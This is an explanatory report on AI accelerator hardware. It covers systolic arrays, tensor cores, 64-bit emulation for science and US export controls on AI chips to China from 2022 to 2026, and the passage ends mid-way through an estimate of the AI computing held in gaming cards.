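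The core of the TPU is a grid of 256×256 small multipliers, called a systolic array. Reading a number from a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than multiplying it, so the grid reads each input once and passes it from cell to cell. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) describes the flow, which also works in a 2×2 grid. Suppose a layer has two inputs, a and b, and two outputs, 2a + 3b and 4a + 5b. The four weights stay in the four cells. The a values enter the top row from the left, and the b values enter the bottom row one clock cycle later. Each cell multiplies its input by its weight, adds any sum arriving from above, sends the result down and passes the input to the right. With two examples, (a, b) = (1, 2) and (3, 4), the cells do the following:

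| Cycle | Top left (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Top right (weight 4) | Bottom right (weight 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2×1 = 2 | | | |
| 2 | 2×3 = 6 | 2 + 3×2 = 8 | 4×1 = 4 | |
| 3 | | 6 + 3×4 = 18 | 4×3 = 12 | 4 + 5×2 = 14 |
| 4 | | | | 12 + 5×4 = 32 |

The bottom row delivers the finished outputs, 8 and 14 for the first example and 18 and 32 for the second. Each input is read once and used in two multiplications, or 256 in Google's grid. But cells sit idle while the grid fills and empties. A batch of B examples takes about 2N + B cycles in an N×N grid, so Google's grid would take about 513 cycles for one example and only 1,512 for a thousand.

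The TPU worked with 8-bit integers, which are usually precise enough for running a network. Multiplying them takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers. The chip's 65,536 cells could each do two operations per cycle, at 700 million cycles per second, for a peak of 92 trillion operations per second.

On six networks that represented 95% of Google's demand, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as an Nvidia K80 GPU or an Intel server processor, and it did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. The K80 was a weak point of comparison because it came from a 2012 design family and had no fast 8-bit arithmetic. But slow memory also limited the TPU. To stay busy, it needed to do about 1,350 multiplications for every byte of weights it fetched. One of Google's most-used networks did only 200, so it could use at most 15% of the grid's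 capacity. Google's second TPU, in 2017, had much faster memory and could also train networks.

### Tensor cores and falling precision

Nvidia put matrix circuits inside its GPUs instead of building a separate chip. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. In one cycle, a tensor core in the V100 of 2017 could multiply two 4×4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and add a third, which takes 64 of each. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) describes the tensor core as a systolic design like Google's TPU, except that the TPU holds the weights still while any number of examples stream past, whereas Nvidia's circuit moves both matrices through the grid. The rest of the V100 was still a general-purpose GPU, so scientists could use it for programs without matrix multiplication.

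Nvidia then added circuits for lower-precision numbers to its data-center GPUs, starting with 16-bit numbers in 2016, followed by 8-bit floating-point numbers in 2022 and 4-bit ones in 2024. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, which makes some of Nvidia's claims about progress hard to interpret. In 2024 the company reported that its GPUs had become 1,000 times as fast for AI in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second to 20,000 trillion. The first figure is for 16-bit numbers and the second for 4-bit, which accounts for a factor of four. Nvidia also calculated the second figure for matrices in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip, which accounts for another factor of two. The remaining improvement is still about 130-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to such mixed comparisons because the number of bits cannot keep falling.

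### Memory and links

The P100 of 2016 was Nvidia's first data-center GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It could read 732 billion bytes per second, more than twice the rate of any data-center card in Nvidia's previous generation, which used the same graphics memory as gaming cards. HBM costs more and at first held less data (16 gigabytes compared with 32), so gaming cards have kept graphics memory. Nvidia's Rubin data-center GPU of 2026 reads 22 trillion bytes per second, compared with about 1.8 trillion for the RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025.

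The P100 also introduced NVLink, a direct connection between GPUs. A language model split across many chips depends on such links, but few games would benefit from them. AlexNet's two cards exchanged data through the slots of an ordinary PC, and RTX 5090s still do, at up to 128 billion bytes per second. Rubin's NVLink carries 3.6 trillion bytes per second, 28 times as much, and joins 72 GPUs in one rack. Nvidia offered NVLink on a few expensive gaming cards but dropped it from that line in 2022. Google has connected its TPUs directly to one another since the second generation.

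### Trends in 102 GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released up to 2025. For each measure, they fitted a curve of constant percentage growth, y = αe^(βt), where t is the year and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. They used the theoretical peak speed of the fastest circuits on each chip, so their speed figures include tensor cores from the year those appeared.

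| Measure | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 1.67 years |
| 64-bit arithmetic, GPUs with many 64-bit cores | 2.05 years |
| 64-bit arithmetic, GPUs with few 64-bit cores | 3.79 years |
| Memory size | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 years |

Few programs run at peak speed, and a single growth rate does not show when a trend reverses. The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top GPUs, for example, rose until the H100 of 2022 and then fell. The next table gives speeds in trillions of operations per second and bandwidth in trillions of bytes per second. The last column divides 64-bit speed by bandwidth.

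| GPU | Year | 64-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Memory bandwidth | 64-bit operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 67 | 2,000 | 3.35 | 20 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 40 | 4,500 | 8 | 5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 1.3 | 4,500 | 8 | 0.16 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 78.6 | 5,000 | 8 | 9.8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 33 | 17,500 | 22 | 1.5 |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 5 | 20,000 | 23.3 | 0.21 |

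In 2020 Nvidia added a 64-bit mode to the tensor cores of its A100, which made the chip more than twice as fast as the V100 at 64-bit arithmetic, according to Nvidia's *Double-Precision Tensor Cores Speed High-Performance Computing*. But five years later it removed most of the B300's 64-bit circuits to make room for faster 4-bit arithmetic. The B300's 64-bit speed is about the same as that of the RTX 4090, a gaming card that does 64-bit arithmetic at a sixty-fourth of its 32-bit speed.

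The MIT team found that AMD's best chip of 2025, the MI355X, had 63 times the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best, the B300, but it was only twice as fast as the B200, which Nvidia was also selling. AMD has since followed Nvidia in giving up 64-bit speed for AI performance. Its MI455X, built for AI, has about a sixteenth of the MI355X's 64-bit speed.

### Simulations limited by 64-bit arithmetic

Once 64-bit speed falls far enough, it limits even simulations that were limited by memory on older chips. Vendors defend these cuts by saying that most simulations spend their time waiting for memory, so faster arithmetic would not help them, but that no longer holds for some calculations on the B300. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives the example of a stencil, a calculation used in many weather and fluid programs that updates each point of a grid from its neighbors. A stencil does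 about half an operation per byte of data. The B300's memory can supply 8 trillion bytes per second, enough for 4 trillion operations, but its 64-bit circuits can do only 1.3 trillion. The stencil therefore runs at about a third of the speed the memory allows.

In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) measured 131 pieces of code from 11 scientific applications and benchmarks, including programs that simulate nuclear reactors, heat conduction, shock waves and the movement of molecules. On AMD's current chips, memory limited the speed of most of them. The limit would instead be 64-bit arithmetic for about 50 of them on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X. All the researchers work for AMD, which plans to sell a chip with strong 64-bit arithmetic, but the calculation is simple and uses published specifications.

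Not all of this code has to run in 64 bits. Many groups that simulate molecules already mix precisions, as the European weather center does. The need for 64-bit precision is strongest where a program must resolve very different scales at once. A researcher in fluid dynamics raises this problem in a post on a Fortran programmers' forum, *The AI era is pulling FP64 hardware away from scientific HPC*, and complains that vendors follow the AI market because it has the money.

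### Emulating 64-bit arithmetic

Scientists can also build 64-bit results from low-precision arithmetic, using a method that the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki and three colleagues published in 2012. It works like long multiplication. A machine that can multiply only two-digit numbers can still find 1,234 × 5,678 by splitting them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78:

- 12 × 56 = 672, which counts 10,000 times
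- 12 × 78 + 34 × 56 = 2,840, which counts 100 times
- 34 × 78 = 2,652, which counts once

The total is 6,720,000 + 284,000 + 2,652 = 7,006,652, which is exact.

To multiply two matrices, the program scales each row of one and each column of the other so that the entries can be treated as integers. It then cuts every entry into slices of about 8 bits, which gives several low-precision matrices. Tensor cores multiply these in pairs without rounding, and the program adds the results in 64 bits. Eight slices give 64 pairs, but the 28 least significant hardly affect the answer, so 36 multiplications are enough. In *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*, Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) found a way to store the sign only once instead of in every slice. This reduces the number of slices needed to seven and the number of multiplications to 28, which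 is 22% fewer.

A newer version, Ozaki II, uses remainders instead of slices. To find 4 × 6, a program can calculate that the product leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7. 24 is the only number below 35 that fits both. Remainders stay small however large the numbers are, so they fit in 8 bits. Matching 64-bit accuracy takes 15 or 16 divisors, and each needs only one matrix multiplication.

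Świrydowicz and colleagues timed Ozaki II on three GPUs. The table gives some of their results in trillions of 64-bit operations per second. The GB300 contains the same GPU as the B300.

| GPU | 1,024×1,024, native | 1,024×1,024, emulated | 16,384×16,384, native | 16,384×16,384, emulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 38 | 7 | 69 | 124 |
| Nvidia B200 | 27 | 8 | 36 | 131 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 64 |

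Emulation is much faster than native arithmetic for large matrices but much slower for small ones, except on the GB300, because cutting and reassembling take too much of the time. It also needs a lot of memory. Multiplying two 40,960×40,960 matrices took about 120 gigabytes with 16 divisors, compared with 37.5 gigabytes without emulation. Emulation has an advantage partly because native arithmetic has become slower. *EmuGEMM* (2026) reports that emulation by slicing reached 44 trillion operations per second on a GPU of the H100's generation, where native arithmetic reached 58 trillion. On the next generation, native speed fell to 36 trillion, and emulation was faster.

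Emulation is usually very accurate. Świrydowicz and colleagues found that Ozaki II with enough divisors closely matched native results even for matrices that greatly amplify small errors. Its answers were also identical on all three GPUs, while the native answers differed slightly, so emulation may make simulations easier to reproduce. In another test, the team multiplied the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which leaves the true product unchanged. Native arithmetic gave the same answer as before, but the emulated answer drifted and was badly wrong once the factors ranged from about 2⁻³⁴ to 2³⁴. This happens because all the entries in a row share one scale, so a very large entry leaves too few digits for the small ones.

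The AMD team had tested a library from the Japanese research institute RIKEN. Nvidia's software first measures the spread of the numbers, then adds slices or returns to native arithmetic if the spread is too wide. These checks took less than 10% of the running time, and Schwarz and colleagues still measured speed-ups of 2.3 times on a GB200 and 13.2 times on a server version of a workstation card. *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (2026) tested Nvidia's library on difficult matrices of this kind, and the library switched to native arithmetic and received the top grade. On a B300, though, a program that switches back is limited to 1.3 trillion operations per second. Errors can also arise after the multiplication, and *Accurate Products, Inaccurate Inverse* (2026) describes a case in which accurate products still lead to a poor matrix inverse.

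### Whether emulation is enough for science

Faster matrix multiplication helps only programs that do a lot of it. If it takes up 20% of a simulation's running time and emulation makes it four times as fast, the simulation takes only 15% less time. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that less than 10% of scientific computing could benefit. That estimate is rough because it reflects just one of the eleven programs they chose, the standard supercomputer benchmark. The eleven don't include quantum chemistry, which makes heavy use of large matrices.

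Matsuoka, who directs RIKEN's supercomputing center, is much more optimistic. Matsuoka calculates that emulation could raise the B300's 64-bit speed from 1.3 trillion to about 135 trillion operations per second, and that stencils and many other calculations could be rewritten as matrix operations. The slices or remainders would stay in fast memory on the chip to avoid adding to memory traffic. Matsuoka acknowledges exceptions, such as the three-dimensional Fourier transform, which many physics programs use. It would take five to seven times as long as the memory alone requires, but would still run faster than with the B300's native arithmetic. Most of these figures come from a model of the hardware, and Matsuoka has promised measurements in a later paper.

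Forty specialists in numerical computing, including Jack Dongarra and one Nvidia researcher, take a middle position in *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (Agullo, Anzt and colleagues, 2026). They expect emulation to work best for large, dense matrices and to be far less attractive for programs limited by memory. They also think low precision itself benefits science, because moving data now takes more energy than arithmetic, and shorter numbers mean less data to move. But emulation does not yet handle division, square roots and other functions well, and nobody has settled whether hardware from different manufacturers should give the same results.

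On this evidence, emulation can replace native 64-bit arithmetic for some programs, but many others would need extensive rewriting or would run slowly on a chip like the B300. AMD and Nvidia seem to accept this, because both still offer 64-bit hardware to scientists. AMD is splitting its range, with the MI455X for AI and the MI430X, due in 2027, for science. Nvidia restored much of the lost 64-bit speed in Rubin and sells the same GPU for AI and science in different racks. The scientific rack holds up to 144 GPUs, which together perform 5,000 trillion native 64-bit operations per second, according to NVIDIA (2026), and was due to go on sale in the last quarter of 2026. Customers include Los Alamos National Laboratory, which will use one of its Rubin machines for national security work, and a supercomputing center near Munich.

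Rubin's 33 trillion operations per second is half of what the H100 offered in 2022. Scientists who need 64-bit precision can keep buying new machines, but they benefit much less from the improvements than AI developers do.

### What the chips still share

Nvidia's gaming cards have had tensor cores, which are circuits for matrix arithmetic, since 2018. Nvidia uses them for DLSS, which lets a game draw a smaller image and has a neural network enlarge it. If a game draws at half the width and half the height of a 4K screen, it computes only a quarter of the screen's 8.3 million or so pixels, and the network fills in the rest. In 2025 Nvidia added a mode that can also generate three whole frames for each one the game draws, so the game computes as few as one pixel in sixteen. DLSS gives players smoother motion for the same money and gives Nvidia a reason to keep tensor cores in every gaming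 card. Developers can use the same cores to run language models.

Many data-center GPUs are closely related to gaming cards. In the MIT team's list, the A40, L40 and RTX Pro 6000 Server are based on designs for desktop PCs and workstations, with graphics memory and very few 64-bit cores. The workstation version of the RTX Pro 6000 can do serious scientific work as well as AI. Hayashi, Hoshino and Katagiri used one to build 64-bit matrix multiplication out of 4-bit arithmetic in *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026). All these products still run CUDA, so programs move between them with few changes.

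A regulator could easily tell a Rubin GPU from a gaming card because the Rubin has HBM and NVLink. Telling an AI chip from a scientific one is harder, because Nvidia sells Rubin for both purposes and AMD's MI430X will run AI as well as scientific software. Many of the laboratories buying these chips also want to train neural networks on them.

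## AI chip export controls and their effects on gaming and science, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China. Like the earlier limits on powerful computers, these controls restrict certain buyers without limiting total production. Officials had to write a legal definition of an AI chip that excluded most chips for games and science, and they have revised it several times.

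### The two limits of 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, started with two limits, and a chip needed a license only if it reached both. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions, and it had to have a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

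Nvidia's A100, its leading data-center GPU of 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It does 8-bit operations twice as fast, which gives the same TPP. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. The A100's links carry 600 gigabytes per second, so officials had evidently set both limits with this chip in mind.

TPP is highest for the arithmetic that AI uses, whereas the US formula of 2006 ignored arithmetic below 64 bits. The H100 scores about 15,800 in 16-bit arithmetic but only 4,288 (67 × 64) in 64-bit. A purely scientific chip with the same 64-bit speed would have stayed below the limit.

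The limit on links protected gamers. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) calculates a TPP of 5,284.8 for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale the same month. The card needed no license because it exchanges data through an ordinary PC slot at only 64 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia could also get a data-center chip below the limits by slowing only its links. It did this with the A800 and H800, made for China with links of 400 gigabytes per second. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the chips inside them as basically identical to the restricted ones. The H800 kept the H100's full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s, using software that made up for the slower links.

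Scientists fared worse with the H800, because Nvidia cut its 64-bit speed from 67 trillion operations per second to 1 trillion, presumably to satisfy separate limits on scientific computers. For about a year, a Chinese laboratory could therefore buy a chip that was excellent for AI but nearly useless for simulations that needed 64 bits, which is the opposite of what a policy aimed at AI should have achieved.

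### Performance density and the exception for consumer chips

In October 2023, BIS replaced the limit on links with a measure called performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters. The change took effect on November 17. A designer could easily evade a limit on TPP alone by dividing an H100 into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of about 3,960, and selling them together. But each chip would also have a quarter of the area, so its performance density would still be about 19.4.

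| Treatment | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| License needed | 4,800 or more | Any |
| License needed | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| License or advance notice | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| License or advance notice | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The minimum of 1,600 keeps phone and laptop processors out of the rule, because their arithmetic units may be densely packed but are too few to reach it.

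Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. At or above that level, a company can still sell them to China if it notifies the U.S. government in advance and officials do not object. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a trade law firm's summary from 2023, describes the purpose as permitting exports "for consumer applications". BIS had dropped the limit on links between chips, which had separated gaming cards from data-center chips by a physical property, and now had to rely partly on how a company marketed its product.

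The next table applies both rules to five Nvidia chips, using the company's specifications. Speeds are in trillions of 16-bit operations per second.

| Chip | Speed | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Links (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | License | License |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | License | License |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |
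| RTX 4090 | 330 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 64 | Free | License or notice |
| RTX 5090 | 419 | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 | 128 | Free | License or notice |

(The H20 and RTX 5090 came out after the 2022 rule had been replaced, so their entries show how it would have treated them.)

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule, and the chip falls just below that rule's thresholds, with a TPP 32 below the limit of 2,400 and a density just under 3.2. Nvidia complied by wasting silicon, since each H20 takes up as much of a leading-edge wafer as an H100 but has less than a sixth of its arithmetic speed.

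### Memory limits and the rules now in force

Total processing performance (TPP) doesn't account for memory, although memory bandwidth mostly determines how fast a chip can run a chatbot. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed an export license because of its memory and its connections to other chips. The government began granting licenses that August in return for 15% of the revenue.

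BIS had already restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a separate product in December 2024, to make it harder for Chinese companies to build their own accelerators. The limit is a bandwidth of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of the memory package. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that this limit generally seems to permit HBM2, an old version, and to restrict newer ones. Once a manufacturer has joined the memory to a processor, the processor limits apply instead. Games and phones use other kinds of memory, so the HBM restriction may be the most selective of the controls, though it also affects the few scientific processors that use HBM.

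In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a much broader framework, with worldwide licensing and what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called a "new control" on the weights of certain advanced AI models. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework, and BIS formally repealed it in November 2026. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the current chip limits under this framework, but the limits on TPP and density date from 2023 and outlasted it.

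Chinese companies can now buy some chips above those limits. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell them the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, for a fee of 25% of the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include customer screening, a ban on military use and testing of every shipment by an independent laboratory in the United States.

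The rules also apply to Chinese companies abroad. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply restricted chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to its office in another country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

The controls also affect some companies that make neither AI chips nor gaming cards. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-center chip unless its designer is on an approved list or someone can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule leaves some foreign designers fewer ways to overcome this presumption. A small company may therefore have to prove that its new networking chip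 is not an AI chip before a factory will make it.

### Gaming cards for China

Nvidia withdrew the RTX 4090 from China after the 2023 rule instead of relying on the notice procedure. It replaced the card with the RTX 4090D, which has 11% fewer cores and so a TPP of about 4,707, just under the limit. The new card cost the same as the 4090 had, and Nvidia said it was about 5% slower in demanding games.

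The RTX 5090D of January 2025 was a more precise adaptation. It had as many graphics cores as the 5090 and ran games at about the same speed, but Nvidia slowed its AI arithmetic by 29%, to a TPP of 4,750. The 2021 limiter had a roughly similar aim, which was to slow cryptocurrency mining without slowing games.

The adapted card satisfied officials only briefly, because its memory was still very fast. After the April 2025 letter, Nvidia replaced it with a second version that had 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a memory bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second, just under a reported limit of 1,400. Chinese players paid the same price for the new card. Most games did not need the other 8 gigabytes, but people who edited video or rendered films at home were more likely to need them.

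For players outside China, the controls have mostly meant paperwork. In October 2026 a US retailer was asking people who bought an RTX 5090 to sign a form promising not to export it, which takes a minute and costs nothing. A more serious problem is that Chinese buyers want the cards for AI. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2023 report of factories in China turning RTX 3090s into AI accelerators, and smugglers who buy cards in American shops leave fewer for players. This may raise prices, but AI developers and small businesses elsewhere also buy these cards, so it is hard to say how much of any shortage comes from the export rules.

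### Scientific users

Chinese scientists have lost more than Chinese gamers have. The October 2022 rules restricted parts for any supercomputer in China that could do 100 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 × 10¹⁵ in 32-bit, within a space of about 1,200 cubic meters. Sellers need a license for ordinary processors as well as AI chips if they know the parts are for such a machine. About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit limit.

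This rule measures the kinds of arithmetic that weather and physics programs use, and it applies even if nobody trains a neural network on the machine. Officials were worried about weapons simulations, which are hard to tell from other simulations by checking only the hardware.

BIS also restricts particular institutions. By 2021 its list included the supercomputing centers in Wuxi, Shenzhen, Jinan and Zhengzhou, along with the centers added in 2015. Scientists have used the Wuxi center's Sunway TaihuLight to simulate earthquakes and the atmosphere, so denying the center parts affects civilian research as well as any military work it does. In March 2025 BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research institute, to the list.

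These refusals and the H800's loss of 64-bit speed are documented harms. Their effect on research is much harder to establish, because Chinese centers largely stopped submitting new machines to the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers in the early 2020s, and because China has built large computers from its own processors.

Universities in other countries have had more worries than proven losses. In 2023, staff at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia feared that the university would lose access to Nvidia's chips because of its ties with Chinese researchers. Since November 2026, exporting data-center GPUs to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil has also required a license unless the buyer is part of a company headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can supply its data center in Singapore without a license if the exporter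 files reports, but the National University of Singapore needs a license to buy the same chips. This will be an inconvenience if officials approve applications quickly, but a delay of many months would matter more because a research grant can run out while the laboratory waits.

### Rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley. Gupta and colleagues cite a report that iFlytek and SenseTime, two Chinese AI companies under US sanctions, had used A100s through a cloud service.

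The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", as an executive order now requires. The rule requires exporters to get a license before sending advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide a significant volume of computing to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already provide such computing have 90 days to get a license.

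Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s or a little over 200 of Nvidia's B300s, which fill three racks. If several data centers operate as one, their chips count toward the same total. A student or a small company can therefore keep renting a few GPUs, but a developer of large language models cannot avoid the rule by dividing its work among linked data centers.

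Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social network, are exempt. The exemption distinguishes between uses of AI, which no earlier limit on chips did. It is hard to enforce because the same GPUs can train both recommender systems and language models, so a data-center operator would have to know what its customers were running. The exemption apparently does not cover science, so a Chinese institute that wanted to rent a thousand H100s for climate research would face the same restrictions as a chatbot company.

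The rule quickly affected buyers who may have had no connection with China. On November 26 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (The Straits Times, 2026) summarized the report and added that the halt might be temporary while the companies worked out how to comply. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or canceled after the rule.

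### How far behind the controls keep China

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States with the best one that Nvidia could export to restricted countries. The B300 has a TPP of about 56,000, which is 23.6 times that of the H20. The gap fell to 3.54 times after the government approved sales of the H200. It was the same under the original 2022 rule, because the H800 had the same TPP as the H200.

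These figures depend on 4-bit arithmetic, which the B300 supports and the H200 doesn't. In 8-bit arithmetic, the B300 is only about 2.25 times as fast as the H200. But the comparison stops in 2025, so it leaves out Nvidia's Rubin, which does 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of 140,000, nearly nine times the H200's. Under a fixed export limit, the gap grows with each new generation of chips until the government raises the limit.

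A buyer with slower chips can buy more of them. Per dollar, the B300 offered 5.16 times the TPP of the H20 and 2.57 times that of the H200. The controls therefore raise the cost of AI in China by less than a comparison of single chips suggests, though using more chips takes more electricity and more links between them.

Critics doubt that even this disadvantage matters much. Gupta and colleagues' main evidence is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. It matched or beat leading open models on several tests, and Tencent's documentation says it was trained on H20s. Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design, 16-bit arithmetic and DeepSpeed, a program that spreads a model's weights and other data used in training across many GPUs. Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software can make up for restricted hardware, and that each new limit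 will lead Nvidia to design another chip just below it.

However, they underestimate the handicap. They put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but in 16-bit arithmetic it is only 15%. Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion weights for each token, and Tencent trained it on about 7 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H20s would take about six weeks to do this training, and 10,000 H100s about six days. Tencent could still train a good model, but a company with as many H100s could have tried about seven versions in the same time.

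The software also helps American developers, who have more chips to run it on. Google introduced the 16-bit format that Tencent used, and Microsoft wrote DeepSpeed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in 2025 that developers spend what they save through efficiency on training better models, so a shortage of chips still holds them back. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and benefits from the controls. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had the opposite interest, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

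Smuggling is a better argument for the critics. Gupta and colleagues describe Chinese companies that stockpiled chips before each new rule, bought them through subsidiaries or found them on underground markets. AIAIAI.FYI reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, which would be over a million H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each. Any estimate of illegal trade is uncertain, but even a third of this amount would be a serious leak. US officials suspect that some chips went through Southeast Asia, and Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, has come under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips, according to The Straits Times.

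Chinese manufacturers cannot yet replace the chips that the controls keep out. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% by 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster. They still doubt that the gap will last. Britain once banned exports of textile machinery, and manufacturers in the United States and continental Europe acquired the technology anyway. Restrictions also give Chinese companies a strong reason to buy domestic chips that they would otherwise ignore.

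Most defenders accept that the controls leak and will not work forever. They hope to delay Chinese military and intelligence uses of AI for some years, and higher costs and fewer chips may be enough to do that. Gupta and colleagues would prefer the government to identify the most dangerous uses of AI, then train models on restricted hardware to see what China could achieve with it. Such tests would show whether a limit still served its purpose, which TPP cannot do, but exporters could not use them to work out which chips they may sell.

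## Gaming hardware as a store of AI computing outside data centers

Most export controls on AI chips apply to hardware for data centers, but gamers own millions of graphics cards that can do the same arithmetic. If a government restricted AI accelerators more broadly, those cards would still be in people's homes. Their value to an AI developer depends partly on how many there are, but more on how many the developer could use at once.

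### Estimating the stock

The estimate multiplies the number of cards sold in each class by the share still in use and by each card's speed relative to an H100. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 100 high-end gaming cards as about 33 H100s. This fits the RTX 4090, which has a third of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Cheaper cards count for much less. An RTX 4070 does about 117 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 0.12 of an H100, and an RTX 4060 about 60 trillion, or 0.06.

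Sales are the least certain part of this estimate because Nvidia does not publish them by model. Jon Peddie estimated that miners and speculators bought 700,000 mid-range and high-end cards in the first quarter of 2021, or 25% of those shipped, which implies total shipments of 2.8 million. At that rate, buyers would have received about 67 million cards from 2021 to 2026. The middle column of the table starts from that figure, and the other two columns vary it. The remaining entries, except for the speeds, are assumptions.

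| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-range and high-end cards sold, 2021 to 2026 | 45 million | 67 million | 90 million |
| Share still in use | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| RTX 4090s and 5090s, as a share of those in use | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| H100-equivalents per RTX 4090 or 5090 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| H100-equivalents per other card | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 1.7 million | 5.5 million | 10.9 million |

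The total leaves out laptops and game consoles, and it includes some cards in offices and old cryptocurrency mines.

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold accelerators totaling about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. The middle estimate for gaming cards is a third of that running total, with a range of a tenth to two-thirds. The share was probably smaller by December 2026, because accelerator sales had been growing fast. Matching 16 million H100s would take 48 million RTX 4090s, more than the total number of cards of any kind in use in the middle column.

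The comparison also overstates how useful gaming cards are for AI, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases H100-equivalents on peak 8-bit speeds. These leave out memory and links between chips, where gaming cards are weakest. Ownership of gaming cards is also far more dispersed. A developer who wanted to use them would have to persuade millions of people, whereas five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

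### Why one developer could use only a small part

Conventional training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, for the weight itself, its correction and the running averages that guide later corrections. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, enough for about 1.5 billion weights. Training a single copy of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take almost 11,000 gigabytes, or the memory of about 450 of these cards.

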